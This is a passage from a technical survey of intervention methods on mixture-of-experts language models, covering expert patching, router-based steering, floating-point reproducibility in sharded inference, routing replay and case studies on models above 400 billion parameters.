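Here S is the simplified model's answer under each rule. No part of the predictor is fitted to measured effects. The errors below are averages over 56 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Prediction | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect at all | 0.122 | 0.300 |
| Attribution patching | 0.068 | 0.148 |
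| Five-step estimate | 0.063 | 0.114 |
| With the correction for switches | 0.025 | 0.060 |

Across three collections with 158 questions, the correction reduced the error of the five-step estimate by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma4. In the test with 32 combinations, it found 79.2% and 83.3% of the largest effects. The gain on Gemma4 was only about as large as its standard error.

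The method took 48 times as long as the experiment it replaces. On Qwen3.6, running all 32 edited versions of a question took 2.3 seconds on an A100 accelerator, while the predictor needed 67 seconds of preparation per question and another 44 seconds for second derivatives. Testing more combinations per question would not close the gap, since the second derivatives alone took 19 times as long as the edited runs. Numerical precision is another obstacle. The main experiments used 32-bit numbers, while in earlier measurements with 16-bit numbers the correction improved the five-step estimate by only 6% on Qwen3.6 and 14% on Gemma4. At 32 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would take 2.7 TB of memory, more than two H200 nodes hold.

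Direct patching is therefore the better default for an MoE model that already runs in a fast engine. Attribution patching can still narrow a long list of candidates. It found 54.2% and 62.5% of the five largest effects, compared with 15.6% for a random choice, but testing only its top candidates would miss many of the largest effects. Testing experts one at a time also misses some important combinations, since adding up the measured effects of single replacements found 69.2% and 76.7% of the most influential ones.

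### Tracing a fact to an expert

The experiments above replaced experts with other experts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to test whether the effect of a whole MoE block comes from one of its experts. Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs simple facts with false alternatives. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured the score of "Virginia" minus that of "Milan". In the corrupted run, they kept the prompt but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens.

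They first patched the output of each MoE block at the last token, from the clean run into the noised one, and picked the layer that restored the most. They then patched single experts in that layer. With g_e as an expert's weight and E_e(u) as its output, the expert's contribution and its patch are

c_e = g_e·E_e(u)

δ_e = c_e(clean) − c_e(noised)

The software adds δ_e to the block's output in the noised run. If the expert was inactive in that run, the second term of δ_e is zero and the patch adds the full clean contribution. Lu and colleagues keep the observed routing fixed when they measure c_e, so the router picks no replacement and the other experts' weights don't change. Otherwise, rescaling would raise those weights, and the difference would mix the contributions of several experts. Fixing the routing also makes the patches of all experts active in either run add up exactly to the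 patch of the whole block.

The layer and the expert were chosen using 128 facts and tested on 128 others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, patching the block in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901. Patching expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% of the block's effect, while patching other active experts in the same layer raised it by about 0.06 on average. When the patch came from a different fact, the effect was −0.032, so the expert's output carries information about the particular fact and does not just push the model towards true answers in general.

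Still, expert 69 is far from being the place where the model stores these facts. Patching the whole block had roughly twice the effect of patching the expert. Expert 69 had an average rank of 2.9 among the active experts, and patching it did not make the true answer the model's first choice in any of the test cases.

Mixtral 8x7B, an older model from Mistral AI that runs two of eight experts, gave a different result. Patching the block in layer 19 restored 0.457, but patching the candidate expert alone restored only 0.099, which was 0.175 less than the other experts active on the same prompts. Patching both experts that the router had selected restored 0.303 more than patching randomly drawn pairs from the layer. A study that patched only the candidate would have found little effect, although the layer clearly matters. Mixtral has fewer and larger experts than Qwen3, which may explain the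 difference, but the two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and the facts that passed the filters.

These patches test whether an expert is sufficient to restore an answer, at least partly. Athmaram and colleagues ran the opposite test on Qwen3-30B-A3B by removing one expert that the router had selected for religious or clock-time prompts. This harmed the expected output no more than removing a comparable expert did. For religion, the difference was −0.09 percentage points (confidence interval −0.43 to 0.24). The model may compensate for the loss of one of its eight active experts. Researchers running either test should also state whether later routers could reselect experts after the intervention, because the condition used by Lu and colleagues defines the contribution only at the patched layer.

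### Steering through the router's scores

Steering methods often change the selection of experts on purpose. The formula given earlier for forcing experts in or out is the one that Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues introduced in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2025). Their first application was to make models follow a supplied document instead of their memory. To find the relevant experts, they ran the same questions with and without a document that contains the answer. For each expert i, they compared the share of the question's tokens for which it was selected:

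Δ_i = p_i(with document) − p_i(without document)

An expert that runs for 30% of these tokens with the document and for 18% without it has a Δ of 0.12. The method then forces the experts with the highest Δ to run and prevents those with the lowest from running. The table shows the percentage of answers that follow the document before and after steering.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
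|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Answer removed from the document | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Facts altered (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Facts altered (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Facts altered (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Control: ordinary questions (MCTest) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

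After steering, Qwen3 follows the document even when it is wrong, for example answering that Google developed the iPod if the document says so. MCTest is a limited control because its questions are about short stories supplied to the model. It does not test whether the edit harms answers from memory, where one would expect damage.

Athmaram and colleagues tested how much of a forced expert's effect comes from the large weight it receives. They forced an expert associated with religious words into the selected set at several weights. At 0.42, close to what a top expert normally gets, the probability of religious words rose to 3.45 times its unedited level. At 0.125 there was no effect, and forcing a random expert did not raise the probability at any weight. The choice of expert therefore seems to determine the direction of the effect, and the weight seems to determine its size. The model rescales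 the weights after the edit, so the experts actually received 0.55 and 0.27, respectively.

OLMoE does not rescale the weights of its selected experts, and the same edit raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. An edit meant to make the model write clock times left the share of digits in its output at 4%. Restoring the original total raised the share to 28%. In a model without rescaling, the total weight therefore also needs to be held fixed. DeepSeek-V3 rescales, so its total stays constant.

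The choice of measurement also matters, because an intervention can change word probabilities without visibly changing the generated text. In Qwen3, steering towards experts that Chinese religious words use made English religious words about seven times as likely as steering towards random experts did, but the generated text hardly changed. A change in generated text can also outlast the edit. Steering towards the experts for clock times raised the share of digits from 9% to 79%, and steering only the first four generated tokens still raised it to 60%, presumably because each digit makes further digits more likely.

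### Shortening a model's reasoning

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to models that write out long chains of reasoning and often keep checking an answer they have already found. They used a language model to label each sentence of this reasoning with one of six roles, including planning, carrying out a step and reflecting on earlier work. They then looked for experts that run more often during one role than on average.

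The router's scores contained most of the information about these roles. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a linear probe on the 128 scores of one layer reached an F1 of 0.608, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Always guessing the most common role gives 0.096. A probe on the 2,048 numbers of the residual stream reached 0.658, and a probe on the 1,152 scores of nine layers reached 0.659. If nine layers were also enough in DeepSeek-V3, their scores would be 2,304 numbers per token, about a third of the size of the residual stream at one layer.

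For steering, Wang and colleagues used separate development questions to choose which experts to edit, then tested four models on four benchmarks. The chosen edits all suppressed planning experts. They shortened the output in all 16 settings, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.5 percentage points. Suppressing the same number of random experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 settings, and an instruction to reason concisely shortened it less than the chosen edits did in all 16. The random control makes the result convincing because it rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the router shortens the text.

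On 100 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing planning experts saved 22% of the tokens, while suppressing reflection experts added 5% and suppressing experts for carrying out steps added 52%. Planning matters because each new round of checking begins with a plan. To test this explanation, the researchers stopped Qwen3.6 at its first answer and steered it either only before or only after that point. Steering only before the first answer slightly reduced the tokens needed to reach it, from 441 to 422, while steering only afterward gave the full saving.

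At 314 points after the first answer, the researchers also had the model continue twice from the same text with the same random seed, once without steering and once with planning experts suppressed. Without steering, the next plan started a new approach 23 times and moved to finish 23 times. With suppression, the counts were 11 and 68. The other plans did neither. When the suppression ended after a short stretch, the model tended to return to the check it had postponed, so a researcher has to keep the edit active for the whole generation.

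All labels came from one language model, without a comparison with human judgement. The routers could also still select among the remaining experts after the edits, so the saving may come partly from the replacement experts and not only from removing the others.

### Steering without changing the scores

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, take the opposite approach and try to add a steering vector that the router cannot detect. Collect the router's learned expert vectors as the rows of a matrix R, so that its scores for an input u are Ru. A vector v with Rv = 0 leaves every score unchanged, because R(u + v) = Ru. All such vectors form the null space of R. If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the rows of R, the part of v in the null space is

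v⊥ = v − QQᵀv

Suppose the input has three numbers and two experts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For v = (0.3, −0.2, 0.5), the projection sets the first two numbers to zero, leaving (0, 0, 0.5). The experts receive the changed third number, but the scores stay the same.

The null space is usually large. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 expert vectors of width 7,168 in each layer, so the null space has at least 6,912 dimensions, and a random vector would lose about 3.6% of its squared length in the projection. A real steering vector could lose much more if it points in the directions that distinguish experts. The method also suits DeepSeek-V3's router, since its sigmoid scores and biases depend on the input only through Ru. But the guarantee applies only to the vector that the router receives. Adding v to the residual stream before normalisation changes the vector's root mean square, which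 changes all the scores.

The edit still alters what the experts return, and later routers react to that. At selected later layers, Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the router's input h′ with the input h0 from an unedited run, and keep only the part of the difference that lies in that router's null space:

h = h0 + (h′ − h0)⊥

Afterwards Rh = Rh0, so the scores at that layer match those of the unedited run, and the router selects the same experts as the fixed selection. This requires an unedited run for every input. During generation, that run would have to process each new token the edited model produces.

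The experiments covered six MoE models with up to 47 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model rates a true answer above common misconceptions, average accuracy rose from 41.0% to 58.6%, compared with 42.2% for an established steering method without the projection. The second task was to replace single facts from CounterFact. The share of cases in which the model preferred the new, false answer rose from 16.8% to 96.3%, but the share of neighbouring facts it still got right fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. For example, an edit that places one Paris museum in Rome would also make the model place most other Paris sights there. A vector that raises the score of "Rome" on every prompt would produce similar figures, so the result is weak evidence that the method edits a fact.

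How much the projection contributed to these gains is also uncertain. On TruthfulQA, the plain difference between two average activations reached 46.5% with the projection. The 58.6% came from a more elaborate vector that also accounts for how activations vary within each group. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with and without the projection only on a third task, so their TruthfulQA and CounterFact results do not isolate its effect.

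They justify the approach with the finding that routing depends more on a prompt's topic than on the model's behaviour. Adding an instruction that makes the model refuse a coding or translation request changed the routing by 0.010 or 0.035 on a measure of divergence, while the difference between coding and translation was 0.415. However, the refusal comparison covered only the tokens of the original request, which are the same with and without the instruction, and this could explain much of the similarity. Wang and colleagues examined the text the model wrote and found clear differences between roles within a single answer.

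### Moving the methods to several nodes

All the models in these experiments fit on one node. The largest has 120 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues say they stopped there because of their computing budget. The table gives the data each method would need for one token of DeepSeek-V3, at 2 bytes per value and 1 byte per expert index.

| Method | Data from other runs or experts | Size |
|---|---|---|
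| Fixed experts, free weights | selected experts in all 58 MoE layers | 464 bytes |
| Experts and weights fixed | selected experts and their weights | 1.4 kB |
| Patching one expert in one layer | one difference vector | 14 kB |
| Steering through scores | a list of experts, the same for all tokens | none per token |
| Null-space correction in all MoE layers | router inputs of the unedited run | 0.83 MB |
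| Predicting switches in all MoE layers | outputs of all 256 experts per layer | 213 MB |

Keeping the expert selection fixed takes little work if the saved choices include the labels and logical expert numbers recommended earlier. A good first test is to replay the choices without any edit and check that the output matches the original run. The test can fail if the two runs round differently and one of them selects different experts.

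Patching a single expert requires its contribution c_e, which must come from the rank that holds the expert or from a separate computation. Zeroing one gate weight and comparing the two totals, as described earlier, gives exactly the quantity Lu and colleagues define. The patch then goes into the total after the combine step, so the expert's rank is no longer involved.

Steering through scores needs no communication between ranks, but on DeepSeek-V3 it requires the version of the formula adapted to sigmoid scores, biases and the node limit. Published interventions on DeepSeek-R1 already change expert weights at that scale. The null-space projection also needs no communication between ranks, because each rank has a copy of the router and the software can project a constant vector once in advance. Its correction for later layers is harder to arrange because the engine may assign the unedited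 request to a different attention group, in which case the saved inputs would have to cross the network before every protected layer.

The switch predictor is the least suited to a model split across nodes. It needs the outputs of experts that did not run, so the engine would have to send the token to all 256 experts in every layer, although the model limits each token to four nodes. It also needs first and second derivatives through every all-to-all. On a model of this size, a researcher would do better to use the same computing time to run each edit twice, once with natural routing and once with fixed experts.

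## Measurements of whether a sharded run can be repeated exactly

Activation patching measures the effect of a patch by comparing a run with the patch to a run without it. This only works if two runs without the patch would give the same result, and on a large model they often don't. Even with the same weights and prompt, the logits can differ slightly, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions varies from run to run.

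### Why the order of addition matters

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for large models, stores seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 1 and 2 it can only represent steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first order, the two small numbers together exceed half a step, so the result rounds up. In the second, each is less than half a step and is rounded away. FP16, another 16-bit format, stores ten binary digits and gives 1.0039 and 1.0049. In FP32, the 32-bit format, both orders give the same result, although other sums can still differ in the last digit.

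Matrix multiplications usually add in 32 bits and round to 16 at the end. This hides most differences, but a tiny one can still push a result across a rounding boundary, and the 16-bit value then moves by a full step. Several things change the order:

| What changes | Effect on the order of addition |
|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | a kernel may divide one token's sum among more processors when the batch is small |
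| Kernel and its settings | different block widths, or a different number of pieces in attention |
| Number of tensor-parallel ranks | each rank adds up its own share first |
| All-reduce algorithm | a ring and a tree combine the ranks' sums in different orders |
| End of prefill | attention groups prompt tokens and generated tokens differently |
| Placement of experts | the combine step first adds up the outputs on the same node |

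*CoRun* illustrates the first row with a kernel that adds four numbers. With one token in the batch, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four tokens, each token stays on one processor, which computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Batch size also affects the second and fourth rows, because engines choose kernels and all-reduce algorithms by the amount of data. The last row follows from DeepSeek's combine step, described earlier, which groups the same eight outputs differently if the engine moves an expert to another node. Changing the number of pipeline stages has no such effect, because no sum crosses a stage boundary.

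### How far the outputs diverge

Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so there is no deliberate randomness. They ran each model in 12 configurations, varying the type of accelerator (two types), the number of accelerators (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across these configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems.

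| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two models write long chains of reasoning, so a small difference has more chances to change a word. FP16 is usually steadier than BF16, but not for the second model. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. All four models are dense and have at most 8 billion parameters, so these results do not measure how much worse routing makes the problem.

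In an example from Yuan and colleagues, at the point where two runs' answers diverged, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave 46.64% and 46.65%. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it was 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly 0 in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so one logit probably moved by a single step. A researcher who used the logit difference to measure a patch could mistake that step for an effect of the patch.

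Generating text magnifies such differences further. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but very few tokens matched after the first difference. Patching studies should therefore compare logits after a fixed text rather than two freely generated answers.

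### The same result at every tensor-parallel size

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which add up a token's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. The kernels do not control what happens between accelerators. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) extends the idea to tensor parallelism.

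Suppose a row-split matrix multiplication has to add four blocks of products, p1 to p4. One accelerator normally computes ((p1 + p2) + p3) + p4, while two accelerators compute (p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4). Zhang and colleagues always use the second order, a binary tree. On one accelerator, the whole tree runs inside the matrix multiplication. On two, each computes one branch and the all-reduce adds the branches. On four, each holds one block and the all-reduce performs every addition. All three setups add the blocks in the same order, so their rounding is identical.

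The experiments covered four dense models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For three of the models, they combined 1, 2, 4 and 8 ranks with three batch sizes, giving 12 configurations. On AIME'24, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 12 different outputs per prompt with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels and exactly 1 with the tree.

Batch-invariant kernels gave one output for all batch sizes at TP 1 and one at TP 2, where two numbers have the same sum in either order. At TP 4 and TP 8, nearly every batch size still gave its own output, so the total is about 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, which explains the figure of 7.87. Llama 3.1 405B uses TP 8, so it needs a fixed all-reduce order as well as batch-invariant kernels.

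On four accelerators, Qwen3-8B took 22% to 63% longer with both changes. Batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10% to 33% and the tree for 5% to 30%. For interpretability, the main benefit would be in testing hooks, because the earlier comparison between a split and an unsplit Llama 3.1 8B could then require identical activations instead of close ones.

### The price of deterministic modes

vLLM and SGLang both offer a deterministic mode, which makes a request's output independent of the rest of the batch within one layout. Measurements published in 2026 put the cost high:

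- Gond and colleagues sent 11 requests to SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Turning on deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.
- *CoRun* reports throughput losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels. In one decode step with 32 requests, the time rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the time per output token on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with four accelerators. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long.

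Each of these papers also proposes a faster method, so its developers had a reason to show how slow the existing modes are. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation in output comes from the engine's choice between them. Detent fixes the few values that this choice depends on, and its time per token is 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard. Repeatability matters even for short answers, since changing only the load on standard SGLang changed its answers to 33 of the 1,319 school-level problems in the GSM8K test.

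*CoRun* keeps the standard kernels and controls the batch shape by prefilling each prompt alone and padding every decode batch to the same size. On the MoE models Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3, it gave identical outputs in all its tests and 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. This is the best evidence that a model of DeepSeek-V3's size can run repeatably. The guarantee does not extend to a different tensor-parallel size, accelerator or kernel version. The method also suits patching sweeps poorly, because 126 patched copies of a prompt would have to go through prefill one at a time instead of together.

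DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that its newer kernels are batch-invariant and add negligible overhead in decode. If other engines adopt such kernels, much of the overhead described above may disappear.

### From a rounding difference to a different expert

A small change in a router's scores can replace one expert with another. If the eighth and ninth experts for a token have scores of 1.4502 and 1.4500, a rounding difference of 0.0003 is enough. The eighth expert has the smallest of eight weights that sum to one, so the swap affects at most one eighth of the total weight, but it replaces that expert's whole output vector. In DeepSeek-V3, a near tie between two groups of experts can also change which four nodes the token may use, replacing every selected expert in the excluded group.

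Near ties between experts' router scores are common. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IsoMoE*, introduced differences the size of rounding errors into 87 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This changed 15.8% of the routing decisions when the router ran in BF16 and 13.5% when it ran in FP32. Running the router in FP32 therefore helps little, because the differences are already in its input.

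The expert kernels may not be the main source of these differences. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) looked for batch dependence in released kernels and confirmed no cases in MoE kernels, though it lists uneven numbers of tokens per expert as a risk. Xin and colleagues found that 18 tuned settings of an MoE kernel for Qwen3-30B-A3B produced the same output, bit for bit, as the setting in SGLang's deterministic mode. It seems more likely that attention, ordinary matrix multiplications and all-reduces produce most of the rounding differences and the router then enlarges them.

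Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routers select different experts when the same text is run through two engines. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates answers and a training engine recomputes the probability of every token. The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, the inference engine, and passed the same texts through Megatron, the training engine, with the same weights. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of the tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

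If each of the model's 48 layers disagreed independently 10% of the time, more than 99% of tokens would be affected. The disagreements therefore cluster somewhat by token, perhaps because choosing a different expert in one layer changes the input to all later routers. These figures come from two engines with different kernels, so two runs on the same engine should normally agree more often.

### Routing replay

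The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is called rollout routing replay. The inference engine records which experts it selects, and the training engine uses those experts in place of its own choice. Let I_i be 1 if the inference engine selected expert i and 0 otherwise. With the training engine's own router scores s_i and input x, the weights and the layer's output are

g_i = I_i·exp(s_i) / Σ_j I_j·exp(s_j)

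y = Σ_i g_i·E_i(x)

For example, suppose the inference engine selected experts 2 and 7, and the training engine's scores are 2.000 for expert 2, 1.450 for expert 7 and 1.451 for expert 8. Without replay, the training engine would use experts 2 and 8, and training would then change expert 8, which played no part in the answer. With replay, the training engine uses experts 2 and 7 with weights of 0.634 and 0.366. The previous section called this rule fixed experts with free weights. In DeepSeek-V3, the sigmoid scores would replace the exponentials, and the biases would have no role because the experts are already selected.

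Ma and colleagues compared the two engines' token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Replay reduced the MoE model's divergence from 0.00154 to 0.00075, which closed almost 90% of the gap with the dense model Qwen3-8B, at 0.00064. It also reduced the number of tokens with very different probabilities in the two engines by a factor of ten.

In Miles, RadixArk's training system, the record is the array of 32-bit expert numbers described earlier. The array omits one token per text, presumably the last, which the engine generates but never has to process. SGLang returns the array with the text, and Miles keeps it across all turns of a conversation. Prefix caching would leave gaps in the record, so Ma and colleagues store the earlier expert choices next to the cache.

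Replay is a form of activation patching in which training software captures one internal variable in one run and forces it in another, for every token and every MoE layer, across separate groups of machines. *MOLT* (2026) used it to train GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, on 256 accelerators. Over 28 updates, the gap between the two engines' log-probabilities stayed between 0.00029 and 0.0012. *MOLT* attributes this to the combination of replay and loading the same checkpoint in both engines. RadixArk did not use replay in its own GLM-5.2 run because it expects little benefit when generation and training run at the same time and other mismatches dominate.

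The record contains only the identities of the selected experts. The second engine recomputes their weights, their outputs and the residual stream with its own rounding, so *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) adds a correction for the numerical mismatch that remains after replay. Zheng, Lin and colleagues also point out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) that replay changes the model being trained, because the training engine no longer follows its own router.

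### A protocol for patching

These results suggest the following procedure for a model split across several machines:

1. Keep the layout the same in all runs that are to be compared, including the number of ranks, the engine version, the number format and the placement of experts. Turn off prefix caching and automatic rebalancing of experts. Leave the same hooks in place in the unpatched run, since a hook can itself change the rounding.
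2. Put the unpatched prompt in the same batch as its patched copies. If it ran alone, the comparison would include the effect of batch size. Use a tree all-reduce and a fixed split in attention, because a ring all-reduce and some attention kernels also depend on a request's position in the batch.
3. Compute the logit difference in 32 bits. The last rank can save the final normalised vector and multiply it by the two relevant rows of the output matrix. With BF16 logits between 16 and 32, any effect smaller than 0.125 would disappear or show up as a full step.
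4. Repeat the unpatched run with different requests in the batch, and then in another layout. Llama 3.1 405B could run at TP 4 and PP 4 instead of TP 8 and PP 2 on the same 16 accelerators. Report the spread for each layout next to the effect.
5. Save the selected experts in every run, as logical numbers, and count how many differ between unpatched runs. Without this baseline, a researcher could attribute rounding changes to the intervention.

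The tensor shapes in an MoE layer can change even when the batch size is fixed. If a patch sends a token to a different expert, that expert processes one more row and the original expert one fewer, which could change the rounding for other requests in the batch. Tests in *CoRun* and by Xin and colleagues suggest that this is rarely a problem with current kernels, but a new engine needs its own test. The simplest test is to replace an activation with an exact copy of itself, which should have zero measured effect on that request and on the others.

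Suppose the logit difference in repeated unpatched runs has a standard deviation of 0.03, and a patch changes it by 0.05 in a single pair of runs. The effect is larger than the spread, but both runs contain noise. If the errors are independent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

√(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042

If the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between a patched and an unpatched run has a standard error of 0.03·√2, or about 0.042. An effect of 0.05 is only 1.2 times as large. If the noise is normally distributed, about 24% of pairs would differ by at least 0.05 without any patch. In a sweep over the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, about 30 layers would appear to have an effect at least this large by chance. Repeating both runs n times, with a different batch each time, reduces the standard error to 0.03·√(2/n).

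| Repeats of each run | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 0.011 | 4.7 |

Eight repeats would be reasonable evidence for one layer chosen in advance, but a search over many layers needs a stricter threshold. Averaging over 100 prompts also reduces the noise, so rounding matters most for claims about single prompts. Running both prompts in the same batch may help too, because the two runs then share their rounding errors up to the patched layer. The researcher can check whether it does by calculating the spread of the eight differences directly.

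A deterministic mode would make all eight repeats identical and reduce the measured spread to zero, but it would not make the effect of 0.05 more trustworthy. The patch changes the numbers that every later layer rounds, so it could still accidentally change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, and the mode would only make the same change happen in every repeat. A researcher who uses such a mode should therefore still vary the layout, or add random changes the size of a rounding error to the patched activation. An effect that is 0.05 at TP 8 but 0.01 at TP 4 cannot yet be attributed to the model.

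In an MoE model, the researcher can help explain the noise by repeating the unpatched runs while forcing the experts recorded in the first one. If the spread falls from 0.03 to 0.01, switches between experts caused most of it. A few repeats with fixed routing would then be enough to distinguish an effect of 0.05 from the noise, but measuring the effect under natural routing would still require the larger number of repeats.

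## Case studies of interventions on models above 400 billion parameters

Rounding noise matters most when a researcher looks for a small effect on a single prompt. Researchers intervening in models above 400 billion parameters have mostly tested for a coarser effect, whether an edit changes what the model writes. Their work covers one dense model, Llama 3.1 405B, and MoE models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Some of the steering results are based on hundreds of trials and others on two worked examples.

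### Injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 405B

Anthropic tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. Researchers computed a vector for a concept, added it to the residual stream at one layer and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, did so before its own text could give the concept away, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the best combination of layer and injection strength.

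In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the test on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model ran in vLLM with 8-bit weights on one rented node with eight H100 accelerators, and vLLM-Lens added the vectors. The researcher could not afford enough accelerators for the 16-bit weights.

The main experiment edited layer 84 of 126, about two thirds of the way through the model. It used two concepts from Anthropic's set, "love" and "all caps", at strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. Two versions of the surrounding prompt served as framings, and each combination had 20 trials:

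2 concepts × 5 strengths × 2 framings × 20 trials = 400 trials

Each framing also had 40 control trials without an injection. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the answers against the four conditions.

None of the 400 trials succeeded, and none of the 80 controls produced a false report. At low strengths, Llama's text was coherent but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, the text mentioned the concept but became incoherent, with long runs of the word "caps", for example. This change occurred at a strength of about 11 for "all caps" and at a lower strength for "love". A finer search around these strengths and tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found no successes.

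A tested combination with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 20 trials only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). The results are therefore evidence against a rate like that of Claude Opus at the tested settings. They are weaker evidence against rare successes, since a rate of 5% would produce 20 failures in a row 36% of the time. Pooling all 400 trials gives a tighter limit, but many of those trials used strengths that were clearly too low or too high.

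A scaling error, such as adding the vector once per rank, would not explain the result. The steering strengths ranged from too weak for the concept to appear to strong enough to make the text break down, so a factor of eight would change only the reported values. Editing only one rank would be a more serious error, but vLLM-Lens steers on every tensor-parallel rank. Comparing results from Llama 3.1 8B on one accelerator and on eight could rule out such an error.

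The 8-bit weights and the small number of concepts are harder to rule out as causes of the null result. Anthropic tested many more concepts, and success might depend on which ones are chosen. The researcher suspects that Anthropic's later training stages, which shape Claude's character as an assistant, explain the difference between the models. The null result is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because Claude and Llama also differ in training data and architecture, and Anthropic has not published the size of Opus.

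Llama might also detect the injected concept without reporting it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller dense model, other researchers found signs of detection that peaked around layers 60 to 62 and dropped sharply before the output. The test on the 405B model scored only the generated text, so it would have missed such a signal. Capturing the residual stream at the 41 layers after the injection would take about 1.3 MB per token, a small amount of data for a few hundred short answers.

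NDIF's paper on its 405B pilot programme reports no experimental result on that model to set beside this one.

### Features and steering in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3 and writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two sparse autoencoders for it. Goodfire trained one on its own general reasoning dataset and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. The autoencoders' file names indicate that they were trained on activations from layer 37 of the model's 61 layers. Goodfire used its own inference engine but does not say how many accelerators it used or how it split the model.

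Some of the features correspond to habits of reasoning, such as backtracking. Since few researchers can run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. The original upload of what the model card calls the logic autoencoder was wrong, and Goodfire replaced it on 17 April, so work built on an earlier download may use the wrong version.

To steer with an autoencoder, a researcher typically adds a feature's decoder vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations. Goodfire usually does this from the first token of a response. On R1, however, steering worked only when it began after the model's customary opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning texts begin with "Okay,".

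Goodfire's explanation is that the opening was so common in training that R1 treats it almost as part of the prompt. As evidence, it reports that some tokens near the end of the opening have far higher average activations than normal. In other models, such tokens appear at the start of the response. If their residual vectors are also much longer, a steering vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less. A steering vector of length 5 is half as long as a residual vector of length 10, but only 0.5% as long as one of length 1,000. This could weaken steering on those few tokens, but not on the ordinary tokens around them.

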